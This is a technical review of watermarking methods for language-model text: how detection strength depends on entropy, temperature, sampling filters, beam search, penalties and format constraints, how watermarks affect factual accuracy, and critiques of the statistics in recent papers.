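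The argument also fails for thresholds that depend on examples of watermarked text. In *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put two watermarks into each text, one that survives edits and one that edits destroy. If the detector finds the first but not the second, it reports tampering. They set the detection threshold for the second watermark so that 1% of intact watermarked texts fall below it. The scores of watermarked text depend on the model's probabilities, so a developer who later added a strong grounding boost would get more reports of tampering on texts nobody had edited.

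Trained detectors carry a similar risk. If the detector uses only the keyed scores, its output on unmarked text still does not depend on the model, so a threshold chosen on unmarked text should carry over to a new decoding setup. If it also uses the words, or if it outputs an estimated probability that the text carries a watermark, it has learned from marked text generated at one temperature with one set of filters, and a developer who changes those settings needs to recalibrate it.

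### Detection

The detection rate, by contrast, depends directly on the model's probabilities. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, give a formula that is easy to check by hand. At each step, their key supplies a random number between 0 and 1 and a secret ranking of the vocabulary. The sampler lays the tokens' probabilities end to end in the order of the ranking and picks the token on which the number lands. High numbers therefore tend to go with high ranks. The detector rescales both to run from −1 to 1 and multiplies them. In unmarked text, this product averages zero. In marked text, it averages about one third of

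1 − Σₖ p(k)²

(PIVOT also hides a message by reversing the order for some tokens, which flips the sign.)

The expression is 0.5 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.0198, about 25 times smaller, when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Random noise in the total grows with the square root of the length, so detecting a signal 25 times weaker takes about 640 times as many tokens. The table gives the same comparison for the two older watermarks, assuming that every token is a choice of the kind shown.

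| Watermark | Average score, unmarked | Average at 50/50 | Average at 99/1 | Tokens for an expected z of 4 at 50/50 | Tokens for an expected z of 4 at 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list, δ = 2, γ = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.517 | 110 | 13,800 |
| Gumbel | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.048 | 64 | 6,900 |
| PIVOT, simplest score | 0 | 0.167 | 0.0066 | 64 | 40,800 |

A logit boost of 4.6 to one of two equally likely tokens raises its probability to about 99%, which turns an open choice into a nearly settled one. Real texts contain both kinds. With 100 choices of each kind, the Gumbel detector's expected z is about 3.9. If grounding settles half of the open choices, z falls to about 2.3, and a detector set for 1% false alarms then misses roughly half the texts.

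Tournament sampling has the same weakness. With two equally likely words, the first round raises the chance that the winner scores 1 from 50% to 62.5%. If the words' probabilities are 99% and 1%, the chance rises only to 50.5%. Further rounds add evidence, but each reduces the remaining uncertainty, so in the 50/50 case the chance of scoring 1 in the second round is only about 61% on average. Dathathri, See and colleagues generally use 30 rounds in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced SynthID-Text. They note that larger models tend to be more certain of the next word and that training on human feedback can also reduce entropy, so a watermark may weaken when a provider upgrades its model.

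Part of this loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a preserving watermark that carries no message, the lowest possible miss rate is

1 − Σₓ min(α, P(x))

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and P(x) is the probability of output x. They state it for a single token, but the formula applies to any finite list of outputs, including whole texts. At α = 1%, the limit reaches zero once no single text has a probability above 1%. That takes 7 tokens at 50/50 and 459 at 99/1. A scheme that achieved this would need the probability of every complete text in advance, and it might not survive any editing, so it is a yardstick and not a practical design. It does suggest that existing detectors lose much more in predictable text than they have to.

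Any proof of a high detection rate requires an assumption about entropy. Zhang et al. assume that no token has a probability above 1 − Δ, for some fixed Δ. A developer can violate this assumption without changing the watermark, by adding grounding, steering or a lower temperature upstream. In tests by He et al., the usual Gumbel detectors missed 0.6% of 200-token texts at temperature 0.7 and 18.5% at 0.3. Anthropic's warning about non-default sampling settings now covers six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

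### An unchanged distribution

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, define the third promise as follows. For every prompt x and output y,

E_ξ[P(y | x, ξ)] = P(y | x)

where ξ is the watermark key and E_ξ is the average over all keys. A single key can be completely one-sided. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, a given key under the Gumbel watermark always picks the same one of them in that context. Half of all keys pick "grey" and half pick "overcast", so the average is right. Zhang and colleagues attach the same condition to PIVOT: its distribution is exact over a fresh secret seed for each document, but not for one particular key.

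Dathathri and colleagues distinguish several levels of this guarantee. The weakest covers one token at a time, and stronger ones cover a whole text or several texts together. The difference matters when a context repeats. Suppose the same four tokens occur twice in a text, each time followed by a 50/50 choice between "grey" and "overcast". Ordinary sampling picks the same word both times in half of all cases. If the Gumbel watermark takes its seed from those four tokens, it reuses the same random numbers and always picks the same word both times. Each choice is still 50/50 over all keys, but the text is more repetitive than ordinary sampling would make it.

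SynthID-Text deals with this by masking repeated contexts. If the last four tokens have already served as a seed in the same response, the sampler skips the watermark for that step. This preserves the distribution of a single response but somewhat reduces variety between responses. A provider can also check for repeats across the last K responses, which preserves the joint distribution of all K, but this weakens detection and takes more computation. The guarantee also requires exactly two competitors in each tournament match. Using more makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the distribution even for a single token.

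The guarantee is also relative to the distribution the sampler receives. Dathathri and colleagues define the model's distribution as the one after temperature, top-k and top-p are applied. If a badly chosen steering vector has made a false answer likely, a distribution-preserving watermark keeps it exactly as likely.

A watermark's guarantee for single texts does not cover choosing among several. In best-of-n, a reward model picks one of n candidates, which helps only if the candidates differ. The standard Gumbel watermark with a fixed key produces n identical answers to the same prompt, so the reward model has no choice to make. Best-of-n would do as well as it does on unwatermarked text if each candidate used a fresh key.

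### Losses that theory rules out

Suppose a researcher grades each true answer 1 and each false answer 0. Under exact preservation with fresh keys, the watermark does not change the average grade, because each answer is exactly as likely as before. Feng and colleagues cite the same result for task performance in general, provided the seeds do not repeat.

Two papers nevertheless report average losses. Ye and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B lost 2.7 points of factual accuracy under a SynthID-style watermark and 3.7 under the Gumbel watermark, when the watermarks were strong enough to detect 90% of watermarked texts with a 1% false alarm rate. Verma and colleagues found lower truthfulness under the Gumbel watermark in all four main models, though the green-list watermark did more damage.

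Both teams attribute the losses to prefix drift, meaning the path the text takes. But ordinary samples drift apart too, so drift alone doesn't explain why the marked answers would be worse. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a SynthID-style output cites "Doe v. Smithson" where the source has "Doe v. Smith". An unmarked run could have made the same error, and a single pair of outputs cannot show that the watermark made it more likely.

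If the proof is right, either the experiments departed from its conditions or the measurements are inaccurate. The two papers' appendices help narrow down the possible explanations.

Ye and colleagues also tested Unbiased Watermark, a scheme designed to preserve the distribution. Out of 1,000 pairs of answers, 71 went from correct to incorrect under the watermark and 35 went the other way. If the watermark preserved the distribution exactly, the two counts would be equal on average, and independent pairs would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand tries. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with a margin of about ±2. The paper's interval, 3.1 to 3.9, is much too narrow for 1,000 pairs, as is one of the other two in the same table. The size of the loss is therefore less certain than the paper suggests, but sampling error probably can't account for all of it.

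Selection could also create a false loss. If the researchers had kept only questions that the unmarked run answered correctly, a second unmarked run would also have looked worse. But 35 answers improved, so the researchers did not apply this filter strictly.

If the watermark uses one fixed key throughout the benchmark, the pairs may not be independent. Chat systems usually end every prompt with the same few formatting tokens. If the watermark takes its seed from those tokens, the first word of every answer gets the same random numbers. A key that happens to raise the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" there will do so on hundreds of questions, so the test has one random draw for that word instead of hundreds.

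Verma and colleagues confirm in their appendix that with a fixed key, the same prompt always produces the same answer. This does not make answers worse on average, because another key could just as well improve them. A fixed key is therefore a better explanation for their safety results, where the watermark made some models more cautious and others less, than for their truthfulness results. If each model were equally likely to gain or lose truthfulness, all four would lose it one time in sixteen, which is not very rare, and two of the three larger models they tested barely changed. Ye and colleagues report that the marked and unmarked runs shared a schedule of random seeds, but not whether the watermark key stayed the same.

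**Repeated contexts.** This explanation does predict a loss, because reused random numbers make text more repetitive. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* that the Gumbel watermark gave more repetitive and lower-quality text than other watermarks, even with masking. That result is hard to reconcile with the proof that masking protects single texts, unless reusing a key across texts contributed.

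Verma and colleagues take the seed from the preceding few tokens, so this effect could occur in their study. It is less likely in the study by Ye and colleagues, who used a decoding setting that forbids any three-token sequence from occurring twice. With that setting, contexts could repeat within an answer only if the seed came from one or two tokens. Ye and colleagues do not report how many tokens the seed came from or whether they masked repeats.

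Verma and colleagues needed different candidates for best-of-n, so they modified the Gumbel watermark in a way that doesn't preserve the model's distribution. Instead of picking the token with the highest keyed score, their version turns the scores into probabilities and draws from those with ordinary randomness. In a choice between two tokens, this lowers a probability of 90% to 81.6%, as they show in the appendix. The same formula lowers 99% to 96.3%. Over 20 tokens with that 99% probability, the chance of drawing the more likely token every time falls from 82% to 47%.

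This would easily explain a loss of truthfulness. But Verma and colleagues report the losses with a Gumbel watermark that meets their definition of preservation, so the modification can explain those losses only if their code also used it in those runs.

The standard Gumbel watermark has no strength setting. Verma and colleagues acknowledge this and vary the temperature instead, so their curve for a "stronger" Gumbel watermark also reflects how temperature affects the model. Ye and colleagues say they calibrated each watermark's strength to reach detection rates of 50%, 90% and 98%, but they do not explain how they did this for Gumbel. Adding tournament rounds to strengthen SynthID would have preserved the distribution, but adding competitors would not.

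Under both watermarks, the loss grows with the detection rate on all three of their models. A watermark that preserves the distribution should cause no loss at any strength, and an unlucky key would not produce this regular pattern. The most likely explanation is that the stronger settings no longer preserved the distribution, although the appendix lacks the detail to confirm it. For Verma and colleagues' results, a fixed key and repeated contexts are both plausible explanations, and the paper doesn't distinguish between them. Repeating each experiment with a few dozen keys and adding a second unmarked run for comparison would settle most of these questions.

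### What users noticed

The largest test of a preserving watermark found no statistically significant change in user ratings. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random share of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, and analysed about 20 million responses. Among users who rated a response, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. The two figures are close to a single result, because both rates are shares of the same total and one falls when the other rises.

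In a controlled study, they also had raters compare marked and unmarked answers that Gemma 7B, a small open model, gave to 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations. The raters saw no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Standard benchmarks showed no significant difference either. The researchers used SynthID-Text with two competitors and masking, and the theory predicts these results for that configuration.

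User ratings could still miss the kind of harm that Ye and colleagues describe. The 20 million figure counts responses, and only a fraction of users rate them. Those who do may not notice a wrong date in a fluent answer. Suppose one request in 20 depends on exact facts from a document, a watermark spoils 3% of those answers, and users notice one in ten of the errors. The share of responses with a noticed error would rise by 0.015 percentage points, about the size of the differences that DeepMind found insignificant. Ratings of single responses also can't show a loss of variety between responses, which Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of their configuration.

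When Anthropic announced its own version of SynthID-Text, it said the watermark has no practical effect on the quality or content of Claude's output. It reported that internal tests found no change in content, creativity or readability, but gave no figures for them. Its other evidence was DeepMind's two studies. The claim is plausible, because the method preserves the distribution if the provider sets it up correctly. But that guarantee depends on how long each key stays in use and whether the system masks repeated contexts, and the announcement doesn't include either detail.

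Anthropic also describes the watermark as working through low-stakes choices, such as "grey" or "overcast". But the sampler uses only the probabilities, which do not measure how much a choice matters. If the model gives the right date a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%, the watermark's random numbers will settle that choice too, even though it matters a lot to the reader. A distribution-preserving watermark still adds no errors on average, because ordinary sampling would also pick the wrong date 40% of the time.

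## Sampling filters and format constraints with a watermark

A distribution-preserving watermark keeps the probabilities it receives, and later changes to the logits can strengthen or weaken a green-list bonus, so the effect of either depends on when it runs. Developers usually turn on a temperature, a filter and a watermark and leave the decoding software to apply them in its built-in order.

### The order in two software packages

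Hugging Face's Transformers library is a common way to run open models, and vLLM is software that serves many users' requests at once from one copy of a model. Both use logits processors, small functions that edit the logits one after another. Hugging Face's *Generate*, a 2024 change to the Transformers code, shows the order in which that library ran them at that time.

| Step | Transformers, 2024 | vLLM |
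|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties, banned words and other built-in rules | Allowed and banned tokens |
| 2 | Watermark | Custom processors that can change the top token |
| 3 | Custom processors | Penalties |
| 4 | Temperature | Temperature |
| 5 | Top-k, then top-p, then min-p | Min-p and other processors that cannot change the top token |
| 6 | Draw | Top-k and top-p |
| 7 | | Draw |

vLLM has no watermark among these steps, so a developer has to add one as a custom processor. According to vLLM's *Logits Processors*, the developer must also declare whether the processor can change which token has the highest logit. A green-list bonus can, so it belongs in step 2. The declaration matters because the sampler picks the token for any request at temperature zero before step 5. If a developer wrongly put the watermark there, those texts would carry no mark at all, while texts at other temperatures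 would carry it as usual.

Both orders apply temperature after a green-list watermark, so a bonus of 2 acts like 2.9 at a temperature of 0.7 and like 1.5 at 1.3. If a provider tunes the bonus at temperature 1 and lets customers choose their own temperature, the watermark's strength varies with each customer's setting. The filters also come after the bonus, so the bonus can keep a green token that top-p would otherwise have removed, as in the four-token example.

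The two packages place the watermark differently relative to penalties. In the 2024 version of Transformers, custom processors also ran after the watermark, so a custom grounding boost would have acted on scores that already contained the green bonus. Hugging Face's code includes a developer's reminder to find a way to specify the order. Later releases may use a different order, so anyone combining a watermark with other settings needs to check the installed version.

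By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities computed from the original logits, before it applies any penalty, temperature or custom processor. A developer therefore can't use them to test how a watermark and another processor combine, because they reflect the effect of neither.

### Why keyed sampling usually comes after the filters

The Gumbel watermark outputs a token, so a filter applied after it has no effect. If the watermark ran on the unfiltered probabilities, it would pick very unlikely tokens as often as unfiltered sampling does. If such tokens together held 5% of the probability at each step, a 200-token text would contain about ten of them, even if the user had set top-p to 0.95 to exclude them. In vLLM, this watermark fits naturally in the final draw, where it can supply the random numbers.

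Tournament sampling can run as a logits processor, because its rounds can be written as changes to the probabilities. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced such a processor for version 4.46.0 of Transformers. The order of the processors matters more here than it does for a green-list bonus, because the wrong order breaks the guarantee that the watermark leaves the distribution unchanged.

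If "grey" has a probability of 70% and "windy" 30%, a temperature of 0.5 alone cuts "windy" to 15.5%. If one tournament round comes first, "windy" ends up at 21.0% on average over the keys. The round changes the odds by a different amount under each key, and temperature then squares those odds, so the changes no longer cancel. More rounds make the problem worse. After 30 rounds, one token usually holds most of the probability, so applying temperature afterward changes little. A user who set a low temperature to get cautious text instead gets text closer to the model's ordinary output at temperature 1.

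Applying a sampling filter after the watermark can let through words that the filter should have removed. If "grey" has a probability of 93% and "windy" 7%, top-p at 0.9 removes "windy". But if one tournament round runs before the filter, a quarter of the watermark keys raise "windy" to 13.5% and lower "grey" to 86.5%, so the filter keeps both words. Averaged over all keys, "windy" then appears 3.4% of the time.

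Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *DHMARK*, turn this practice into an explicit requirement. They start from the set C of tokens that survive temperature and truncation, and define the distribution that a deployed system really samples from:

P̃(x) = P(x) / Σ_{y∈C} P(y) for x in C, and 0 for every other token

They argue that a watermark should follow the filtered distribution P̃ rather than the full distribution P, because forcing unlikely tokens from the whole vocabulary can make the text unnatural, especially where one word is nearly certain.

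A watermark can respect P̃ without preserving it. DHMark, the watermark they built on this principle in August 2026, stays inside the filtered set but shifts probability within it. The provider signs a short record and expands it into many one-bit equations. Each candidate token counts as a vote on one equation, and the sampler favours tokens whose votes agree with the record. If those tokens have too little total probability, it falls back to ordinary sampling. Anyone can later collect the votes from a text and compare them with the signed records, without the provider's secret key.

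With 30 prompts per configuration, Fu and colleagues detected the watermark in 97% to 100% of texts under eight kinds of editing and reuse. They had no false alarms on unmarked text or on text checked against the wrong context. Zero errors in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%, so the test is too small to show that the rate is as low as the 1% used in other studies.

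### Temperature and truncation

The best recent figures on temperature come from He and colleagues, who had OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1 8B continue 1,000 web texts from their first 50 tokens. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that detectors missed at a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over the three models. The "usual detector" is the best of the existing detectors, which add up a score for each token. The chi-squared test sorts the scores into bins and compares the count in each bin with the expected count. The inverse-transform watermark uses a keyed random number and a keyed ordering of the vocabulary, much like PIVOT.

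| Watermark | Temperature | Tokens | Missed by the usual detector | Missed by the chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.7 | 200 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Gumbel | 0.7 | 400 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Gumbel | 0.3 | 200 | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Gumbel | 0.3 | 400 | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| Inverse transform | 0.7 | 200 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Inverse transform | 0.7 | 400 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Inverse transform | 0.3 | 200 | 38.7% | 21.8% |
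| Inverse transform | 0.3 | 400 | 27.1% | 3.6% |
| SynthID | 0.7 | 200 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| SynthID | 0.7 | 400 | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| SynthID | 0.3 | 200 | 58.8% | 36.4% |
| SynthID | 0.3 | 400 | 44.4% | 10.4% |

All three watermarks are easy to detect at a temperature of 0.7, but at 0.3 the usual detector misses more than half of the 200-token SynthID texts. Some loss was certain because lowering the temperature reduces entropy.

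The small benefit of extra length at 0.3 is more surprising. If every token added new evidence, doubling the length should have cut the Gumbel misses from 18.5% to about 1%, but they fell only to 15.1%. Repetition is a likely reason, because a text stuck in a loop reuses the same keyed numbers, so its second half adds little evidence. A minority of very predictable texts could also produce this pattern.

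The chi-squared test does much better on long texts, partly because it responds to repetition, which can cause the false alarms described earlier. When He and colleagues removed the repeated scores, the distribution-based tests became slightly worse but remained comparable to the usual detectors. The advantage in the table should therefore not be attributed to a stronger watermark signal alone.

In 2024, Dathathri et al. reported that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than comparable methods, but here it is the hardest of the three. Differences in the detectors may explain much of the gap. He et al. scored SynthID with simple rules and general tests that need no training, whereas Hugging Face described a detector that developers train for their own watermark and recommended using at least 10,000 examples. In the same 2024 announcement, Hugging Face warned that the watermark is less effective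 on factual answers, which agrees with the low-temperature results.

None of this should be applied to the green-list watermark, which He et al. left out because each token is either green or red and their tests would reduce to the usual count of green tokens. Lowering the temperature may even have the opposite effect on this watermark, because it amplifies the green-list bonus when the bonus is applied before temperature scaling, as the earlier example showed.

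They also varied only temperature, not the filters, so the effect of truncation has to be calculated. The expression 1 − Σ p(k)², which sets the strength of PIVOT's signal, gives a rough guide. It is 0.62 for the four weather words at temperature 1. Top-p at 0.9 removes only "sugary" and lowers it to 0.61. Top-k with k = 2 lowers it to 0.47, slightly below the 0.49 from halving the temperature. At 0.47, a detector needs about 1.7 times as many tokens as at 0.62.

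Ordinary top-p settings should therefore weaken the watermark less than low temperatures do. At a top-p of 0.9, the filter can raise Σ p(k)² by at most a factor of 1/0.81, or 1.23. The loss is greatest where one token already has at least 90% of the probability, because the filter removes every alternative and leaves no signal at that step. Such steps carried little signal before filtering, but predictable text has many of them.

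*MarkTune* (December 2025) trains the watermark into the model's weights instead of adding it during decoding, so there is no separate watermarking step to put in the wrong order among the logit processors. The mark stays detectable across decoders. Detectors that don't rely on a watermark look for statistical patterns typical of machine-written text. Sampling settings can change those patterns directly, so the failure of such a detector under new settings is no evidence that a keyed detector would also fail.

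### Beam search and greedy decoding

Some systems search for a high-scoring text instead of drawing tokens at random. Greedy decoding takes the highest-scoring token at every step. Beam search extends several partial texts at each step and keeps those with the highest total scores.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found early on that beam search strengthens the green-list watermark with little increase in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. Beam search counts the green bonuses in each candidate sequence's total score, so it can keep a slightly less natural word that leads to several good green words later, whereas ordinary sampling chooses each word without evaluating what could follow.

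Later results on code fit this finding. Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, compared their own watermark, described below, with six others on three small code and general models. Under sampling, the basic green-list watermark ranked third to fifth among those six on Python tasks. Under beam search, it ranked first in four of six comparisons and second in the other two. The rankings can be compared between sampling and beam search, though the scores may not be.

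Beam search is much less suitable for distribution-preserving watermarks, whose guarantee assumes a random draw. Suppose one word has a probability of 60% and another 40%. Without a watermark, greedy decoding always picks the first. For a quarter of the keys, one tournament round raises the second word's probability to 64%, so greedy decoding picks it instead. Over many rounds, the watermark can make greedy decoding pick much less likely words.

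Yu and colleagues' data contain a hint of this. For one model under beam search, they compared all methods over a range of 13.4% to 39.6% on pass@1, the share of programming problems that a model solves at the first attempt. Their definition of the range implies that every method, including SynthID-Text, scored at or below 13.4% in one setting and at or above 39.6% in another. For SynthID-Text, they varied only the number of keys. A correct implementation should show no such loss under random sampling, so developers have good reason to leave random sampling on, as it is in Hugging Face's example code for SynthID-Text.

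### Repetition penalties

Penalties discourage a model from reusing tokens. Presence and frequency penalties subtract fixed amounts from the logits of tokens already used, so they can be applied before or after a green-list bonus with the same result. The usual repetition penalty instead divides a positive logit by a factor such as 1.2 and multiplies a negative logit by the same factor, so the result depends on whether the bonus is added before or after the penalty.

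The same watermark bonus and repetition penalty can produce different watermarks in different software, depending on which is applied first. Suppose a repeated green token has a logit of 3, the bonus is 2 and the penalty factor is 1.2. vLLM adds the bonus before applying the penalty, so the token gets (3 + 2)/1.2 = 4.17, compared with 2.5 without the watermark, and the effective bonus is 1.67. If the logit is −3, the effective bonus is 2.4. The 2024 version of Transformers applied the penalty first and kept the full bonus of 2 in both cases.

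A penalty can also combine with a watermark to cause an error that neither would cause alone. Suppose a program has to reuse the variable name "total", which has a logit of 6.0, while the unused name "sum" has 3.5. The penalty alone lowers "total" to 5.0, which is still above 3.5. A green bonus of 2 alone raises "sum" to 5.5, which is still below 6.0. With both applied, "sum" has 5.5 and "total" has 5.0, so greedy decoding writes the wrong name.

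A penalty could make the watermark easier or harder to detect. It breaks loops, which gives the watermark new contexts and so more independent evidence, but it also removes the repetition that makes the chi-squared test so effective at low temperatures. These effects are inferred from how the methods work, and measuring their size would require an experiment that varies the penalty and the watermark together.

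### Grammars and fixed formats

Many applications need output in an exact form, such as code that compiles or valid JSON. A constrained decoder enforces the form by banning every token that would break it, so a watermark bonus on a banned token has no effect. If only one token remains, the watermark key cannot influence the choice, and the token carries no signal.

A watermark may have no effect even when the format permits two tokens. Suppose a field must contain either "true" or "false", each a single token, and half the vocabulary is green. For half of the keys, both words have the same colour, so the bonus doesn't change their relative probabilities. All the permitted tokens share a colour a quarter of the time when there are three, and about 6% of the time when there are five.

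A decoder should apply the grammar's token ban before the sampling filters. If top-k keeps 50 tokens and the grammar then bans all 50, no tokens remain to sample. vLLM applies its list of allowed tokens before its filters, so only permitted tokens reach them.

Forced tokens also add noise to the detector's count. In a 200-token program, 100 tokens might be forced and the other 100 green 69% of the time, which is the rate from the earlier table for two equally likely tokens. The expected number of green tokens is then 119, and z is about 2.7. If the detector skipped the forced tokens, the same excess of 19 would give a z of 3.8. For a fixed format, a parser can find many of the forced positions without access to the model.

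GDW, the July 2026 method from Yu and colleagues, uses a grammar in both generation and detection. While the model writes, a parser tracks which tokens could continue a valid program in Python, Java or Go. GDW gives the green bonus only to those tokens. It doesn't ban the others, which simply keep their original logits. It also doubles the bonus for "content" tokens such as variable names and literal values, which have higher entropy than keywords, operators and brackets. The detector gives content tokens the same double weight:

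z = Σ r(xₜ)·(gₜ − γ) / √(γ(1−γ)·Σ r(xₜ)²)

Here gₜ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and r is 2 for content and 1 for syntax. In the 200-token example, if the forced tokens are all syntax and the free ones all content, the weighting alone raises the expected z from 2.7 to 3.4. The weighting doesn't bias the count in unmarked code, because the weights don't depend on the key. But the formula counts every token, and code repeats many pairs of adjacent tokens, so repetition can still cause false alarms, as described earlier.

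Yu and colleagues tested GDW on 200-token programs. They varied each watermark's strength, plotted detection performance against pass@1, and scored each method by the area under the curve. GDW came first in all 20 main comparisons, beating the next best method by 0.006 to 0.067. The smallest lead, on a Python benchmark of 164 problems, is weak evidence by itself, but the consistency across languages is better evidence.

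Yu and colleagues measure detection by F1, which combines the share of marked texts caught with the share of flagged texts that really are marked. They report F1 at a 1% false alarm rate, where a useless detector would score about 0.02, yet none of the roughly 200 scores in their main results falls below 0.666. A detector that flags everything scores two thirds when half the texts are marked. Their threshold may therefore have been looser than 1%, at least for weak watermarks, and a score of 0.67 probably means almost no useful detection. SynthID-Text scored between 0.68 and 0.74 in the sampling tests on Python.

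On one model under beam search, removing any part of GDW lowered its score. The full method scored 0.860, compared with 0.832 without the weighted detector, 0.817 without the grammar check, and 0.800 without any distinction between content and syntax. On Java, raising the multiplier for the content bonus from 2 to 5 lowered the score from 0.942 to 0.897.

The grammar check would add nothing in a stack that already bans invalid tokens, because withholding a bonus from a token with zero probability has no effect. A developer with a constrained decoder could therefore skip the check and keep the weighting. This would also save time, since GDW slowed generation by about 14%, mostly because of the parser, compared with 4.5% for the basic green-list watermark.

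Editing can still weaken the watermark. When Yu and colleagues removed the comments from marked programs, GDW's score fell from 0.869 to 0.736. Comments are high-entropy prose, so they may carry much of the watermark, and a user can delete them without affecting the program. Replacing "True" and "False" reduced the score about as much, to 0.729, although this should alter few tokens. The editing tool may also have changed the code's layout.

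### Choosing among whole sentences

A task can leave little freedom at each token and still allow several good answers. A German sentence may have dozens of acceptable English translations, even though most words become nearly certain once the first few are chosen. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) argues that token-level watermarks fail to use this choice among answers because they commit to a single path from left to right.

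SeqMark, a method from January 2026, watermarks whole sentences. An embedding model turns each candidate sentence into a vector representing its meaning, and a key divides the vector space into green and red regions. The system generates candidates until it gets one in a green region or runs out of attempts. Every candidate has already passed through the temperature, the filters and any format rules, so the watermark never promotes a token that the filters or rules would have banned.

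In earlier sentence-level methods, good translations of a sentence tend to land in the same region because they mean nearly the same thing. Le and colleagues call this region collapse. If that region is red, the system must either output a bad translation or leave the sentence unmarked. SeqMark first samples 50 likely sentences, computes their average vector and subtracts it from each candidate's vector, which leaves the differences between candidates. In translation, this reduced the candidates' average cosine similarity from 0.97 to 0.01 and spread them over many more regions.

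The table compares SeqMark with KGW on single sentences, short summaries and short programs, using models of about 7 billion parameters. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of marked and human-written texts.

| Task and quality measure | Quality, no watermark | Quality, KGW | Quality, SeqMark | Caught / false alarms, KGW | Caught / false alarms, SeqMark |
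|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English (COMET) | 87.4 | 87.4 | 87.1 | 37% / 27% | 77% / 23% |
| News summaries (ROUGE-L) | 20.5 | 20.1 | 21.6 | 30% / 5% | 100% / 23% |
| Python (pass@1) | 33.8 | 15.0 | 33.6 | 31% / 4% | 86% / 27% |

COMET and ROUGE-L both compare an output with a human reference. SeqMark kept quality close to the unmarked level on all three tasks, while KGW cut the share of solved programming problems by more than half. In translation, SeqMark detected twice as many marked sentences as KGW, with slightly fewer false alarms. Its advantage on summaries and code is harder to judge because it also produced far more false alarms there.

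A false-alarm rate near one in four is too high for almost any practical use, but it is hard to avoid when testing a single sentence. The probability that an unmarked sentence lands in a green region by chance is about equal to the green share of the space. If that share is a quarter, a detector needs at least four sentences, all green, to bring the false-alarm rate below 1%. Le and colleagues' paragraph results are therefore more informative. On translations of 8 to 10 sentences, at a 1% false-alarm rate, SeqMark detected every marked text, compared with 11% for KGW and 30% for the better of the two earlier sentence-level methods.

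SeqMark's drawback is that its detector has to recompute the average vector, so it needs the model and the original prompt, and must reproduce the same samples. KGW's detector needs none of these. A provider that later changed the temperature or added a steering vector could shift the average and weaken detection of older texts, unless it kept the old setup. Le and colleagues trained a small network to predict the average from the prompt. This removed the need for the model, but F1 on translation fell from 80.2 to 71.4. If a format permits only one answer, every candidate sentence is the same, so SeqMark can't embed a watermark by choosing among them either.

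## Keeping to the source text under a watermark

When a model answers from a supplied document, some words have to match the document exactly. If the document is a memo about a meeting, many dates could complete the sentence "The meeting is on May …", but only one agrees with the memo. A watermark influences that choice like any other, and here the decoder has no grammar to rule out the wrong dates.

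Ye and colleagues tested this problem most directly. They measured how often watermarks make a model misstate facts from the source text, then combined a watermark with four methods for reducing such errors.

### Measuring the loss

The test passages were Wikipedia text taken from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Each passage contained at least three facts of the same kind, and each question asked for one or more of them. The 1,000 questions were split evenly among numbers, dates, identifiers such as names and codes, and descriptions such as "relatively minor". The model answered every question twice from the same passage with the same sampling settings, once with a watermark and once without.

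An answer counted as wrong if it left out a required fact, changed a value or contradicted the passage. The researchers used rules to check the numbers, dates and identifiers, ignoring harmless differences in format. Annotators labelled the descriptions, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

The net loss of factual accuracy is

Δ = (answers that went from right to wrong − answers that went from wrong to right) / all answers

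Under MorphMark, one of the watermarks in the appendix, 164 of the 1,000 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of 12.1 points. Under TextSeal, another of the watermarks, 77 changed from right to wrong and 38 from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.9 points. Two ordinary samples from the same model also disagree on some questions, so counting only the 77 would have nearly doubled TextSeal's apparent harm.

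The main experiment covered six watermarks and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. For each combination, the researchers adjusted the watermark's strength until the detector caught 50%, 90% or 98% of marked texts at a 1% false alarm rate. They therefore measured losses at fixed detection rates rather than fixed strength settings.

### The factual margin

Whether a watermark spoils a fact depends on how far the right token is ahead of its rivals. Ye and colleagues call this lead the factual margin:

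ε = z(right token) − max z(any other candidate)

Here z is the token's score in unmarked decoding. In the earlier example of the meeting on May 12, the margin is the score of "12" minus the score of "21". Both prefix drift and the watermark's effect on the date itself can shrink this margin.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine. Suppose "12" and "21" are the only candidates, the margin is 3, and drift reduces it to 2. The watermark then adds 2 to the logit of each green token, and each token is equally likely to be green or red. The table gives the average over all four ways to colour the two tokens.

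| Condition | Chance of "12" | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 95.3% | |
| Green-list bonus only | 90.7% | 4.5 |
| Drift only | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| Both | 81.1% | 14.2 |

The bonus favours "12" and "21" equally often, but it lowers accuracy on average because a token at 95% can rise by at most 5 points and can fall by much more. Drift and the bonus together lower accuracy by 2.5 points more than the sum of their separate losses, because drift moves the choice closer to even, where a bonus has more effect.

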